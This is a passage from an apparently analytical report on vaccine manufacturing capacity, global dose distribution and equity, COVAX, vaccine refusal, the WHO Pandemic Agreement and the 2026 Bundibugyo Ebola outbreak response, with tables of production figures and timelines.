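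A viral-vector vaccine goes through similar filling and testing, but its active ingredient has to grow inside living cells. Workers grow the cells in larger and larger tanks and add the carrier virus, which multiplies inside the cells. They then separate the virus from the cell debris and mix it with a liquid that keeps it stable in a refrigerator.

*Pandemic-response adenoviral vector and RNA vaccine manufacturing* (Kis, Tak and colleagues, 2022) models both processes at industrial scale. The table gives its central estimates.

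| | mRNA | Viral vector |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest production step | Wrapping the mRNA in fat | Growing enough cells |
| Time for one production line to make a billion doses | 5 months | 12 months |
| Tank volume needed for a billion doses a year | 29 litres | 6,800 litres |
| Cost of building that capacity | $70 million | $343 million |
| Yearly running cost | $720 million | $112 million |
| Cost per dose, including filling | $2.39 | $0.54 |

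The times are for a plant already running and leave out quality testing. They are also uncertain, and the likely range for the viral vector is 7 to 21 months. For mRNA, the fat bubbles form almost instantly, but each mixing device can handle only a thin stream of liquid. Pfizer's engineers ran eight pairs of pumps side by side because they didn't want to rely on an untried bigger device.

### What ran short in 2021

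Early in 2021, mRNA manufacturers struggled to get enough of the specialised fats their vaccines required. Fortune (2021) reported that glass vials and sterile filling lines were also scarce. In March, CEPI's Richard Hatchett said companies were starting to run short of raw materials, disposable items and equipment, according to Medical Xpress (2021). mRNA plants also needed enzymes and chemical building blocks that few suppliers made to pharmaceutical standards.

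Pfizer's vaccine needed about 280 components from 86 suppliers in 19 countries. A shortage of any one component, even an ordinary one like a filter, can stop production.

Governments made some of these shortages worse for other countries. The United States used the Defense Production Act to put American orders first. The Serum Institute of India complained that this blocked exports of the bags and filters it needed to make Novavax's vaccine, according to BloombergQuint's *Largest Vaccine Maker Warns of Delays as U.S. Prioritizes Pfizer*. The economist Chad Bown examines whether price limits in the American contracts and the rush to open new plants worldwide also worsened the shortages. Both seem plausible, since suppliers had less reason to expand if they couldn't charge more, and new plants competed for the same inputs.

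Output was erratic as a result. Factories in the European Union made 7.8 million doses in January, 114.7 million in March and 69.4 million in the first 26 days of April, according to the Global Commission for Post-Pandemic Policy's *COVID-19 vaccine production, to April 26 2021* (2021).

AstraZeneca, which relied on outside manufacturers, had particular trouble and cut its first delivery to the EU from 120 million doses to 30 million, according to *Mapping global vaccine production* (Barry, 2021). *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* describes how teaching the process to more than 16 contractors strained the company's staff and added risk. The approach later succeeded, with factories in 12 countries supplying more than three billion doses in 2021 and 2022, according to *Accelerated and intensified manufacturing of an adenovirus‐vectored vaccine*.

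### Why a two-week batch says little about billions of doses

A manufacturer with the right materials can make trial doses quickly, as the Serum Institute did in two weeks for Bundibugyo Ebola. But a trial needs far less vaccine than a global vaccination campaign. About 22,000 people received the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in its main trial, at two doses of 30 micrograms each, so the trial used roughly 1.3 grams of mRNA. Giving 70% of today's 8.3 billion people two shots at the same dose would take 11.6 billion shots, or about 350 kilograms of mRNA, more than 250,000 times as much.

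Making more doses requires bigger equipment and more factories, and engineers have to show that the vaccine they produce is the same as the one that worked in the trial. They also need ingredients in quantities that suppliers may never have made. *Considerations for mRNA Product Development, Regulation and Deployment Across the Lifecycle* describes companies going from less than a gram of mRNA to millions or billions of doses within months. A factory usually takes three to four months to reach full output, according to Airfinity's *COVID-19 Vaccine Production and surplus doses* (2021), which tracked production site by site.

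Suppose a company starts mass production on day 30, as soon as the trial doses are ready. The first large batch would clear testing on day 140 at Pfizer's original pace of 110 days, or on day 90 at the later pace of 60 days. Day 90 would be in time for authorisation on day 100, but that one batch would contain a few million doses, and the factory would not reach full output until about day 120 to 150.

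Vial-filling capacity also limits how many doses can be made. A line that fills 575 six-dose vials a minute without stopping can fill about 5 million doses a day, but Kis and colleagues assume that filling lines achieve about 60% of their theoretical output. At that rate, filling 11.6 billion doses in 100 days would take about 40 such lines, and most sterile filling lines are normally used for other medicines.

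### What the world made, and what companies had forecast

Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020. The table uses the available counts closest to three, six and twelve months after that date.

| Time since first authorisation | Date | Doses made worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | End of December 2020 | More than 70 million by Pfizer and BioNTech alone |
| 3½ months | 17 March 2021 | 508 million |
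| 6 months | End of May 2021 | About 2.2 billion |
| 12 months | End of November 2021 | About 9.3 billion (forecast made in May) |
| 13 months | End of December 2021 | About 11.2 billion |

There is no reliable count of the doses that existed worldwide on the day of authorisation, but the total was probably in the tens of millions. Of the 70 million doses Pfizer had made by the end of the year, only about 50 million had passed quality control, according to GMA News' *Pfizer has produced more than 70 million COVID-19 vaccine doses so far*. The year-end figure for 2021 comes from *11 billion COVID-19 vaccines produced in 2021*, which IFPMA, the drug industry's international federation, issued shortly before the year ended. Airfinity's counts do not account for whether doses had been put into vials, so some of these doses were not yet ready to use.

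Companies' forecasts were much too high. They expected to make 800 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2020 but made only 20 to 30 million, according to *Contrary to Pharma Company Promises, COVID-19 Vaccine Producers Are Not on Track*, by the American campaign group Public Citizen. The production figure must be too low if Pfizer made 70 million, but even 100 million would have been an eighth of the forecast.

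The total production target for 2021 depended on which vaccines were included. In March, Barry put the target for eight leading vaccines at 11.8 billion doses. In May, Airfinity put all companies' targets at 22 billion, including vaccines still in trials, and forecast that they would make about half that. The forecast was very close to IFPMA's final figure, but IFPMA also used Airfinity's data, so the two may not be fully independent. Airfinity's forecast was more accurate than the companies' targets because it allowed for the slow start at each factory and Airfinity corrected its model as deliveries came in.

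How long would it take to make 11.6 billion doses at the rates of 2021?

| Production rate | Doses a day | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| From first authorisation to 17 March | 4.8 million | 2,400 |
| Average for 2021 | 30.7 million | 380 |
| June 2021 | 40.7 million | 285 |
| Last quarter of 2021, as forecast in May | 53 million | 220 |

The world would have needed more than six years to make enough doses at the pace of the first few months, and more than 200 days even at the fastest pace.

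In May 2021, Evenett and Linley argued in *How Much Vaccine Will Be Produced This Year?* that companies should concentrate on getting more out of existing factories, and that adding new ones was probably not the top priority. Public Citizen wanted governments to suspend patent rules so that more manufacturers could start production, and pointed out that 32 of the 71 sites in Airfinity's data had not made any vaccine by the end of July. Evenett and Linley were roughly right about the annual total, but in a faster epidemic the first few months of output would matter far more.

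The 2021 figures also make the newer platforms look more productive than they were. In June, Sinovac and Sinopharm made almost 60% of the world's doses, according to the Global Commission for Post-Pandemic Policy. Their main vaccines contain killed coronavirus, which factories must first grow in bulk. Growing a deadlier virus safely would be much harder, so these factories might be of little use in some outbreaks.

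### Ways to shorten the delay

#### Manufacturing at risk

Pfizer had tens of millions of doses by the end of 2020 because it began commercial production in September, two months before it had an efficacy result. It spent about $500 million on expanding manufacturing before authorisation. Governments would probably have to pay for several such efforts. If each candidate has a one in five chance of working, they need to back about five to expect one success. Companies that start this early may also not know how much vaccine to put in each dose.

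#### Standby plants

Kis and colleagues think spare mRNA capacity would be much cheaper to keep than spare viral-vector capacity. Most of the cost of an mRNA vaccine is materials, which aren't needed while a plant is idle, whereas a viral-vector plant has high costs for buildings and staff even when it is idle. They estimate that building enough equipment to make 11.6 billion doses in 100 days would cost about $3 billion for mRNA vaccines and about $14.5 billion for viral-vector vaccines. These figures exclude filling, and the materials for that many doses would cost billions more. Kis and colleagues also assume that suppliers could deliver everything at once, which they couldn't in 2021.

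An idle plant can also lose the skills it needs. From 2012, the US government paid Emergent BioSolutions to have a factory in Baltimore ready for a pandemic. Cott and colleagues reported that in 2021, after the factory had taken on two COVID-19 vaccines, Emergent discarded up to 15 million Johnson & Johnson doses that might have been contaminated. Congressional investigators later put the total loss at nearly 400 million doses. A plant that makes a routine vaccine every year is more likely to keep experienced staff and working equipment, but switching it over in an emergency interrupts the routine supply. Kis and colleagues warn that losing childhood vaccines could do more harm than COVID-19 in some places, especially in Africa.

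#### Stored inputs

Governments could store filters, vials, fats and enzymes, or pay suppliers to keep extra stock. Many of these inputs go into several vaccines, so a government can buy them before it knows what the next disease will be. Some expire, so manufacturers would have to use them in routine production and replace them. A shortage of any one input would still limit how many doses manufacturers could make from the reserve.

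#### Smaller doses

Halving the mRNA in each dose doubles the number of doses a batch provides. Moderna's original Covid-19 vaccine contained 100 micrograms per dose and Pfizer's contained 30, so a factory could make more than three times as many doses of Pfizer's from the same amount of mRNA.

Smaller doses can protect more people even if each dose is less effective. Suppose a million full doses of a single-dose vaccine would prevent illness in 95% of the people who received them. If the same supply were split into two million half doses that were only 70% effective, it would protect 1.4 million people instead of 950,000. But researchers have to test the smaller dose, and a 100-day schedule leaves little time for that.

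Self-amplifying RNA could reduce the dose much further because it copies itself inside the patient's cells. Kis and colleagues estimate that one production line could make a billion doses in about a month, and filling vials would then become the bottleneck. Japan approved the first such vaccine for COVID-19 in 2023.

### What economists think early capacity is worth

In *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (2021), Juan Camilo Castillo and colleagues estimated that the capacity to make another billion courses of COVID-19 vaccine a year would bring the world $576 to $989 in benefits per course, while governments were paying roughly $6 to $40. Companies therefore received only a small share of the benefit from building factories faster, which is a good reason for governments to pay for the extra capacity. The estimate assumes that a pandemic is already under way and that the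 vaccines work.

Spending money before a pandemic is harder to justify, because the factories might stand idle for decades. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) considers a programme that would allow the world to make enough vaccine for 70% of its people within six months. It concludes that the programme, which would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards, would be worth several hundred billion dollars more than it cost.

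The estimated chance of a pandemic is based on outbreaks over the past four centuries, so it doesn't include any extra risk from deliberate attacks. The capacity would also be of very little use if scientists couldn't find a working vaccine. Even if everything went well, six months of production after an authorisation on day 100 would end around day 280. The programme looks like a good investment, but it would still leave most people unvaccinated for months.

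### Who could make the doses now

Demand for COVID-19 vaccines has fallen steeply since 2022, and companies have closed production lines or moved them to other products. The peak output of 2021 is therefore a poor guide to how many doses the world could make at short notice. China, India, Europe and the United States still have most of the large factories.

Some governments now pay manufacturers to reserve vaccine production capacity. In 2023 the European Commission signed contracts with several manufacturers that let it order up to 325 million doses a year in an emergency. Two doses for 70% of the EU's population would be about 630 million, which would take nearly two years to make with this reserve alone. In Britain, Moderna has built a factory that could make up to 250 million doses a year in a pandemic, enough to give 70% of the British population two doses in about five months.

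African countries import about 99% of the vaccines they use, and the African Union wants the continent to make 60% of them by 2040. A WHO-backed centre in Cape Town has developed its own mRNA vaccine and is teaching the method to other manufacturers. BioNTech has installed modular mRNA units in Rwanda, and the Institut Pasteur in Senegal has built a new vaccine plant. In 2024 Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, launched a fund of up to $1.2 billion to support African manufacturers.

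These plants need regular customers. The South African company Aspen got a licence to sell Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine under its own brand, but had received no orders by mid-2022. Moderna paused its plan for a factory in Kenya in 2024, citing a lack of demand.

The United States has been withdrawing support for mRNA vaccines. In May 2025 it cancelled an award of about $590 million to Moderna for bird flu vaccines. In August the health department announced it was ending the 22 mRNA projects mentioned earlier, which it had funded through BARDA, its agency for developing emergency medical products. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said mRNA vaccines did not protect effectively against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and influenza. The vaccines' protection against catching COVID-19 did fade quickly, but they kept preventing severe illness.

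The cancelled projects were mostly for research and development, so ending them did not directly close commercial factories. But Coller points out that some of the work was on scaling up production, and that companies have little reason to prepare for biological attacks if the federal government, the main customer, stops buying. He reports that China now accounts for 46% of the mRNA vaccines in clinical development. He wants Congress to restore the money and the Pentagon to set up its own programme to manufacture mRNA countermeasures.

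### The "warm start" proposal

In *Deterrence by Resilience*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in August 2026, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues argue that as AI speeds up vaccine design, the move to large-scale production will become the main weakness. They call for the United States to be ready for a "warm start".

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a National Strategic Bio Readiness Reserve. Companies would sign contracts before any crisis, promising the government a share of their capacity, perhaps 10%. In return, the government would guarantee them business whether or not an emergency came. The reserve would cover mRNA and viral-vector production, filling lines, laboratories, computing and the staff who run trials. The companies would rehearse regularly with the government. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also want officials to use the Defense Production Act in peacetime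 to find bottlenecks and agree on contracts in advance.

The model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which American airlines have promised aircraft to the military since 1951. The government has called on it three times, most recently for the evacuation of Afghanistan in 2021. It shows that companies will keep such a promise for decades if they get enough regular business in return.

But a passenger jet can carry troops within a day, whereas a vaccine factory needs a new template, the right materials and weeks of testing before it can deliver anything. A 10% share would also be small. American factories made 105 million doses in May 2021, a good month, according to the Global Commission for Post-Pandemic Policy. At a tenth of that rate, it would take nearly four years to make two doses for 70% of Americans. The reserve could still be very useful if it got the first doses to health workers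 early and gave the government time to bring in the other 90%. Congress would first have to pass a law to create it.

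## Who receives doses, and how late

By the end of 2021, factories had made nearly enough COVID-19 vaccine for 70% of the world's people, but in low-income countries fewer than one person in 25 had received a full course.

### Coverage and delay by income group

| Country income group | Fully vaccinated, 8 December 2021 | Fully vaccinated, 3 January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 68.8% | 75% |
| Upper-middle | 50.1% | 76% |
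| Lower-middle | 29.8% | 60% |
| Low | 3.6% | 23% |

The 2021 figures, from Watson and colleagues, exclude China. The later figures, from WHO's *Update on Global COVID-19 vaccination* (2023), include it, and this difference accounts for much of the apparent rise in the upper-middle-income group.

The group averages also hide wide differences between countries in the same region. By the end of 2023, the share of people who had received at least one dose ranged from 0.3% to 89% across countries in WHO's African Region, according to *COVID-19 Vaccination Coverage*.

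How much longer poor countries waited for COVID-19 vaccines than rich ones depends on the measure. Britain gave the first dose outside a trial on 8 December 2020. COVAX, the scheme that Gavi, CEPI, WHO and UNICEF ran to buy vaccines jointly and share them out, reached its first recipient in a poorer country 39 days later, according to Healio's *COVAX to end as COVID-19 vaccines move to routine immunization programs* (2023). But Gavi (2024) identifies that country as India, which has the world's largest vaccine manufacturer. Ghana, the first country to receive a COVAX shipment from abroad, got its doses on 24 February 2021, 78 days after Britain's first dose. Burundi did not start vaccinating until October 2021, as *COVID-19 Vaccines* records, and North Korea and Eritrea had not started by the end of January 2022.

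The date a country starts vaccinating is a poor guide to how many of its people are protected. Low-income countries took until about January 2023 to vaccinate 23% of their people. Rich countries had probably passed that level by the middle of 2021, so the lag in coverage was around a year and a half.

### Why poorer countries waited

Rich governments signed contracts with manufacturers in 2020, before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Anthony So and Joshua Woo calculated in the *BMJ* that by mid-November 2020, high-income countries had reserved just over half of the doses then under contract, although they had 14% of the world's people. COVAX had to raise money before it could sign contracts, and Gavi acknowledges that this fundraising took many months. By January 2022, low-income countries had received 0.2 billion of the 12 billion doses distributed worldwide, or less than 2%, although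 they had almost 9% of the population.

Early orders paid for manufacturing to start before the vaccines were approved, which shortened the wait for everyone but also put the buyers first in line. A 100-day vaccine would need even earlier orders, which could again give the buyers priority.

COVAX also depended heavily on one manufacturer. In February 2021 it forecast about 337 million doses for the first half of the year, including 240 million from the Serum Institute of India. COVAX shipped vaccine to 100 countries in its first six weeks of international deliveries. Then India had a severe wave of its own and halted vaccine exports, and COVAX received no more doses from the Serum Institute until late November. Any government would face the same pressure to keep the doses its factories made during a deadly epidemic.

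The mRNA vaccines had to be stored between −60°C and −80°C, and Gavi reports that almost none of the 92 lower-income countries eligible for donor-funded COVAX doses had freezers that cold. COVAX partners delivered 948 of these freezers to nearly 70 countries in 2021 and 2022. They also had to stabilise electricity supplies, install back-up power and train people to maintain the equipment. A government can do this work before an outbreak, but a vaccine that keeps in an ordinary refrigerator avoids most of it.

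Some doses arrived close to expiry. In April 2021, the Democratic Republic of the Congo gave up 1.3 million doses that it could not use in time, and COVAX sent them to five other African countries. Donated doses were a bigger problem because rich countries often gave them at short notice and near the end of their shelf life. UNICEF said that poorer countries turned down more than 100 million of them in December 2021 alone, mostly for that reason.

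Liability terms held up deliveries too. Manufacturers wanted buyers to cover the cost of injury claims, since the vaccines were new. COVAX set up a compensation fund for the countries that relied on donors, but this did not solve the problem for refugees and people in areas outside government control, because aid agencies could not take on the risk. COVAX had set aside up to 100 million doses for these groups by the end of 2021. Gavi describes just two deliveries, 1.6 million doses for Afghan refugees in Iran and 840,000 for refugees in Uganda.

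Finally, many countries had no system for vaccinating adults, as their clinics, staff and records served children. The World Bank approved $12 billion for vaccines, tests and treatments in October 2020, but by June 2021 it had approved vaccine projects in only 25 countries. Gavi had planned to pay for delivery only in unusual cases, but stepped in that month with $775 million.

Supply seems to have been the main obstacle in 2021. By the end of that year, only four low-income countries had received enough vaccine to cover 40% of their people, according to UNDP, the UN's development agency. But more supply would not have been enough everywhere. UNDP's *Vaccine Equity and Speed* (2022) reports that the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Sudan had used only about a third of the doses they had received.

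Once vaccine was plentiful, support for delivery could raise coverage substantially. Coverage in Liberia rose from 20% at the start of 2022 to 74% in May 2023, after mass campaigns involving religious and community leaders. Tanzania went from 2% to 54% during 2022, after a change in national policy. These gains did not come until the third year of the pandemic.

### What COVAX promised and delivered

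COVAX aimed to supply 2 billion doses worldwide by the end of 2021, and to cover 20% of the population in the 92 lower-income countries. It shipped almost 1 billion doses that year, less than half its global goal. For the 92 countries, Gavi reports a much smaller shortfall of 13%, with 830 million doses against a target of 950 million.

COVAX also supplied a small share of the world's doses. By late 2021, a group that checked its allocations for WHO had approved 730 million doses, compared with about 8 billion given worldwide. In WHO's *Achieving 70% COVID-19 Immunization Coverage by Mid-2022*, the group complained that rich countries had largely bypassed COVAX.

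For the poorest countries, though, COVAX was often the main source of doses. Gavi cites modelling from Imperial College London in which vaccines averted 909,000 deaths by the end of 2022 in the African countries that COVAX supplied with donor money, 73% of them through COVAX doses. Across all 92 countries supplied this way, COVAX doses averted more than 2.7 million deaths in the same modelling, or 21% of all deaths averted by vaccines there. Gavi helped run COVAX and has reason to present it well, but many countries had no other large supplier.

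COVAX closed at the end of 2023 after delivering nearly 2 billion doses. It still had billions of dollars unspent, according to Down To Earth's *COVID vaccines pillar COVAX to wind down by year-end*. The money had come too late to buy doses when they were scarce, and demand was falling by the time supply was plentiful.

### Deaths averted, and deaths from unequal supply

Watson and colleagues estimated how many deaths COVID-19 vaccines averted in their first year. They fitted a transmission model to the deaths in each of 185 countries and territories, then reran it without vaccines, keeping everything else that affected spread the same. The 95% interval was 13.7 to 15.9 million deaths averted when they used officially reported deaths, and 19.1 to 20.4 million when they used excess deaths.

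Their results also allow a rough estimate of f, the share of harm averted, for each income group. The table adds the deaths averted to the excess deaths that occurred between the start of the pandemic and December 2021.

| Country income group | Deaths averted by vaccines | Deaths that occurred | Share averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8.0 million | 2.5 million | 76% |
| Upper-middle | 4.2 million | 4.7 million | 47% |
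| Lower-middle | 7.4 million | 9.7 million | 43% |
| Low | 0.18 million | 1.1 million | 14% |
| World | 19.8 million | 18.0 million | 52% |

The global share is lower than the earlier figure of nearly 60% because Watson and colleagues count more deaths. The 76% for rich countries is probably too high because it comes from a model in which countries such as Britain reopen on the same dates in 2021 even without a vaccine, which no government was likely to do.

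The figure for low-income countries is much less certain than the narrow global intervals suggest, because many deaths there go unregistered. The model's estimate based on reported deaths is about 20,000 deaths averted in those countries, roughly a ninth of the estimate based on excess deaths.

How many people died because supply was unequal? Watson and colleagues approached this by raising coverage in countries that had missed international targets:

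- If every country that COVAX supplied with donor money had reached COVAX's target of 20%, a further 156,900 people would have survived (147,800 to 165,400).
- If every country had reached WHO's target of 40%, the figure would have been 599,300 (577,700 to 622,400).

These numbers are small compared with 19.8 million, but neither scenario comes close to equal supply, since rich countries had already reached almost 70%. In low-income countries, meeting the 40% target would have more than doubled the number of deaths averted. Sam Moore and colleagues estimated in *Nature Medicine* in 2022 that a more radical change, sharing doses according to need, would have saved more than a million lives by the end of 2021.

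All these scenarios assume that health services could have used the extra doses, which was not true everywhere. They also concern a disease that mostly killed older people, and low-income countries have young populations. If a disease killed young adults as readily as older people, the same gap in supply would be far deadlier.

### Does unequal supply endanger rich countries too?

In January 2022, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that low vaccination rates had created perfect conditions for new variants (UN News, *COVID-19*). A virus can mutate whenever it copies itself, so more infections mean more chances for a variant that escapes the vaccines rich countries have already used.

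COVID-19 supports the claim that unequal vaccine supply produces new variants less clearly than campaigners often suggest. Alpha and Delta both appeared in 2020, before mass vaccination began, so unequal supply can't have caused them. Omicron is a better candidate, but nobody knows where it arose. It may have evolved during a long infection in one person with a weak immune system, which could happen in a well-vaccinated country. South Africa, where scientists identified it, had asked manufacturers that same month to delay deliveries because vaccine supply exceeded demand.

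The argument also depends on vaccines preventing infection. Once Omicron was spreading, even widely vaccinated countries had enormous numbers of infections, which gave the virus many chances to mutate. Barnsley and colleagues acknowledged that wider vaccination might even have favoured variants that escape immunity.

The case for sharing doses is stronger if the vaccine blocks transmission well. Rich countries could then end local spread, but travellers would keep bringing the disease back from places without vaccine. Any country below the coverage needed to stop an outbreak would remain exposed. This risk would arise within months, even without new variants.

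### Refusal and slow uptake

Even an unlimited supply of vaccine would not protect everyone. In high-income countries, full vaccination against COVID-19 rose by only about six percentage points between December 2021 and January 2023, although doses were abundant. A quarter of people were still not fully vaccinated. Some were young children, but many were adults who had decided against it.

People over 60 accounted for more than 80% of COVID-19 deaths, so they had the most to gain from vaccination. The world had enough vaccine for all countries by late 2021, but a year later median coverage in this age group was only 76%, according to HealthDay's *COVID-19 Vaccine Primary Series Coverage 76 Percent in Adults*. In 64 poorer countries, about 75% of the health workers governments planned to vaccinate had completed their first course by April 2022, according to Devex's *Some LICs make COVID-19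 vaccination progress but far from 70% target*.

Low coverage can result from late delivery as well as refusal. Early in the pandemic, Julio Solís Arce and colleagues surveyed people in ten low- and middle-income countries and found that about 80% were willing to be vaccinated, compared with 65% in the United States. The doses came so late that some of this willingness had faded. Ted Chaiban, who led the international effort to speed up vaccination, told Devex that Omicron had passed through many countries and people felt the danger was over. At the end of 2022, lower-income countries expected to need 550 million COVAX doses in 2023, but by mid-September they had asked for 120 million.

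Refusal limits how much a vaccine can reduce transmission. If a quarter of people go unvaccinated and the vaccine is 90% effective, vaccination alone can stop an outbreak only if R is below about 3.1, according to the coverage formula used earlier. Vaccination alone would not stop an outbreak of something as contagious as Delta, even with unlimited doses.

Confidence has since weakened in some rich countries. In the 2024–25 school year, 3.6% of American kindergartners had an exemption from at least one required vaccine, a record at the time. Only about 23% of American adults took that season's COVID-19 vaccine. Canada lost its measles-free status in November 2025 after a year of continuous spread.

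These figures are a poor guide to how many people would accept a vaccine in a deadly outbreak. Few people now fear COVID-19 or have seen measles, and more might get vaccinated if they were frightened. But a vaccine authorised in 100 days would have less safety evidence behind it than the ones people refused in 2021, as its opponents could correctly point out. Assessors should have a good reason before assuming that uptake would be much higher than rich countries achieved for COVID-19.

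### Mpox in 2024 and the new stockpile

Even an existing vaccine can reach people late, as happened with mpox. The United States approved the Bavarian Nordic vaccine in 2019, and American clinics gave more than a million doses when mpox spread internationally in 2022. Poorer countries had very little access, although parts of Africa had lived with the disease for decades.

CEPI's *2023 Annual Progress Report* describes an "intensifying and increasingly widespread outbreak" of the most virulent form of mpox in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that year. WHO declared an international emergency on 14 August 2024. The first large donation, about 99,000 vaccine doses, reached Kinshasa on 5 September, and vaccination began on 5 October, 52 days after the declaration. Africa's public health agency had estimated that the continent needed about 10 million doses.

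This response met the 100 Days Mission's standard before the 100 days began, because a licensed vaccine was already in production. The people most at risk still waited well over a year for doses after the outbreak worsened. Their government did not approve the vaccine until June 2024, and WHO did not give its own clearance, which helps UN agencies buy a product, until September. Most of the existing doses belonged to richer countries, which had to decide to donate them.

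On 27 August 2026, Gavi and its partners launched a global stockpile of mpox vaccine, due to start operating in September. According to WHO's *Global initiative launched to improve access to mpox vaccines* (2026), Gavi pays for the stockpile, while WHO, UNICEF, the Red Cross federation and Médecins Sans Frontières coordinate the supply. Any country can apply for doses during an outbreak. Countries eligible for Gavi's support receive them free, and wealthier countries get them just as quickly but pay afterwards.

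The same group already runs stockpiles for yellow fever, meningitis, Ebola and cholera. The mpox stockpile should remove the wait for donations, and regular purchases give the manufacturer a reason to keep producing. Its size had not been announced by early September, according to Gavi's *How a new global mpox vaccine stockpile could help the world respond* (2026), so outsiders could not judge how large an outbreak it could handle.

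Gavi's First Response Fund is its more useful tool against an unknown disease. It keeps up to $500 million available to buy vaccine in the first days of an emergency. COVAX had no comparable fund in 2020. At an illustrative $10 a dose, the fund would buy 50 million doses, enough to give one dose each to about 8% of people in low-income countries, but only if a manufacturer had doses to sell.

### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

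The WHO Pandemic Agreement is meant to prevent a repeat of the unequal access to vaccines seen in 2021. Manufacturers that join its system would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests as they make them, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025). They would donate half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices.

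If the rule had applied to all manufacturers in 2021, WHO would have had about 2.2 billion doses to distribute, more than twice what COVAX shipped. But in the first six months after authorisation, companies made only about 2.2 billion doses in total. A fifth of that would have given two doses to about 220 million people, or 5.5% of the population of low- and lower-middle-income countries. That would have covered health workers and some of the people at highest risk, but most people would have had to wait.

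None of this is in force. Once countries settle the annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, the agreement will still need 60 ratifications. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly gave negotiators another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes two competing models:

- African countries want governments to keep control of pathogen samples and raw genetic data. Companies would sign binding contracts to share benefits before getting access.
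- The European Union wants to build on existing laboratories and databases, with more flexible terms. It and other industrialised countries worry that strict contracts from the earliest stage of research would slow development and encourage companies to avoid the system.

Both sides have a point about speed, because heavy paperwork could slow the response, but so could a government that withholds a sample because it expects nothing in return. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Pakistan's delegate told the November session that countries will share quickly when they "can see what comes back".

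That session went better than earlier ones. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that its Brazilian co-chair spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits. In WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments repeated their aim of finishing the annex by May 2027. Ratification would take more time after that.

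The United States will not take part in the WHO pandemic agreement. Its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the World Health Assembly this when it adopted the agreement, according to UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge* (2025). Some of the largest vaccine makers are American. They could still choose to sign contracts with WHO, but the US government could stop the doses from leaving the country, and the agreement gives WHO no power to overrule a national export ban.

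### What a global average leaves out

Setting f to 52%, the global share of deaths averted, implies that 48% of the harm would remain. The remaining share was about 24% in high-income countries and 86% in low-income countries.

A better global average would not reveal this, because low-income countries have too few people and too few recorded deaths to affect it much. Even if vaccines had averted no deaths in those countries, the global share would still have rounded to 52%. An assessor can avoid the problem by stating f separately for each income group and asking whether releasing a model would still be acceptable if the outbreak reached the countries where f is lowest.

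## What the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak showed

In 2026 an Ebola outbreak tested every part of the medical response in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), where vaccines and drugs are hard to deliver. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, one of several related viruses that cause Ebola disease. It spreads mainly through contact with the bodily fluids of people who are ill or have died, and it killed 30% to 50% of patients in its two earlier outbreaks. By 4 December the DRC had confirmed 12,668 cases and 6,289 deaths, according to Xinhua's *Ebola outbreak eases in parts of DR Congo, but insecurity threatens containment* (2026). This was the second-largest Ebola outbreak, after the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016.

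### From the first report to an efficacy trial

On 5 May, WHO learned of an unknown illness that was killing people, including health workers, in Ituri province in north-eastern DRC. The national laboratory in Kinshasa tested 13 blood samples on 14 May and confirmed Bundibugyo virus in eight of them the next day, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The table counts days from 5 May and gives confirmed figures for the DRC only.

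| Date in 2026 | Day | Event | Confirmed cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May | 0 | WHO receives the first report | None yet | None yet |
| 15 May | 10 | DRC declares an outbreak | 8 positive samples | Not reported |
| 17 May | 12 | WHO declares an international emergency | 83 (21 May) | 9 |
| Around the end of May | About 26 | CEPI awards the first vaccine contracts | 282 | At least 42 |
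| Before 24 July | – | Serum Institute of India makes trial doses in two weeks | 896 (17 June) | 232 |
| 24 July | 80 | First volunteer receives a Bundibugyo vaccine | 3,605 (30 July) | 1,587 |
| 25 August | 112 | Day 100 of the emergency: two vaccines in early trials, none authorised | 5,794 (26 August) | 2,786 |
| October | – | Tumaini efficacy trial starts with a vaccine for another ebolavirus | 8,728 (6 October) | 4,205 |
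| 30 November | 209 | First Bundibugyo-specific vaccine enters Tumaini | 12,366 (29 November) | 6,082 |

The count for the end of May comes from The Nation's *CEPI allocates about US$60 million for Bundibugyo Ebola vaccines*. Xinhua's *Ebola slows in parts of DR Congo* (2026) and *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026) report the official Congolese counts for October and November. WHO published the other counts.

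The share of confirmed patients who had died rose from 11% in late May to 26% in mid-June and 44% at the end of July, and is now about 50%. A regulator using CEPI's fastest route to authorisation, which depends on early estimates of the death rate, would have badly underestimated the danger. Regulators at least had two earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks as a guide, which they wouldn't have with a new pathogen.

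The response missed the 100 Days Mission's 25 August deadline for vaccines and treatments, and only partly met its goal for tests. WHO had cleared three laboratory tests for emergency use, according to IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus* (2026). But 75 days into the emergency, IPPS had found no approved Bundibugyo test that health workers could use beside the patient.

The first Bundibugyo-specific vaccine, from Oxford University and the Serum Institute, entered efficacy testing 199 days after the DRC declared the outbreak. In 2020, the Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines entered efficacy testing 198 days after scientists published the coronavirus's sequence. The Bundibugyo vaccine took 129 days from its first volunteer to an efficacy trial, compared with 133 for Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. The 199-day and 198-day counts start from different events, and the viruses are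 very different, but there is little sign here that vaccines reach efficacy trials faster than they did in 2020.

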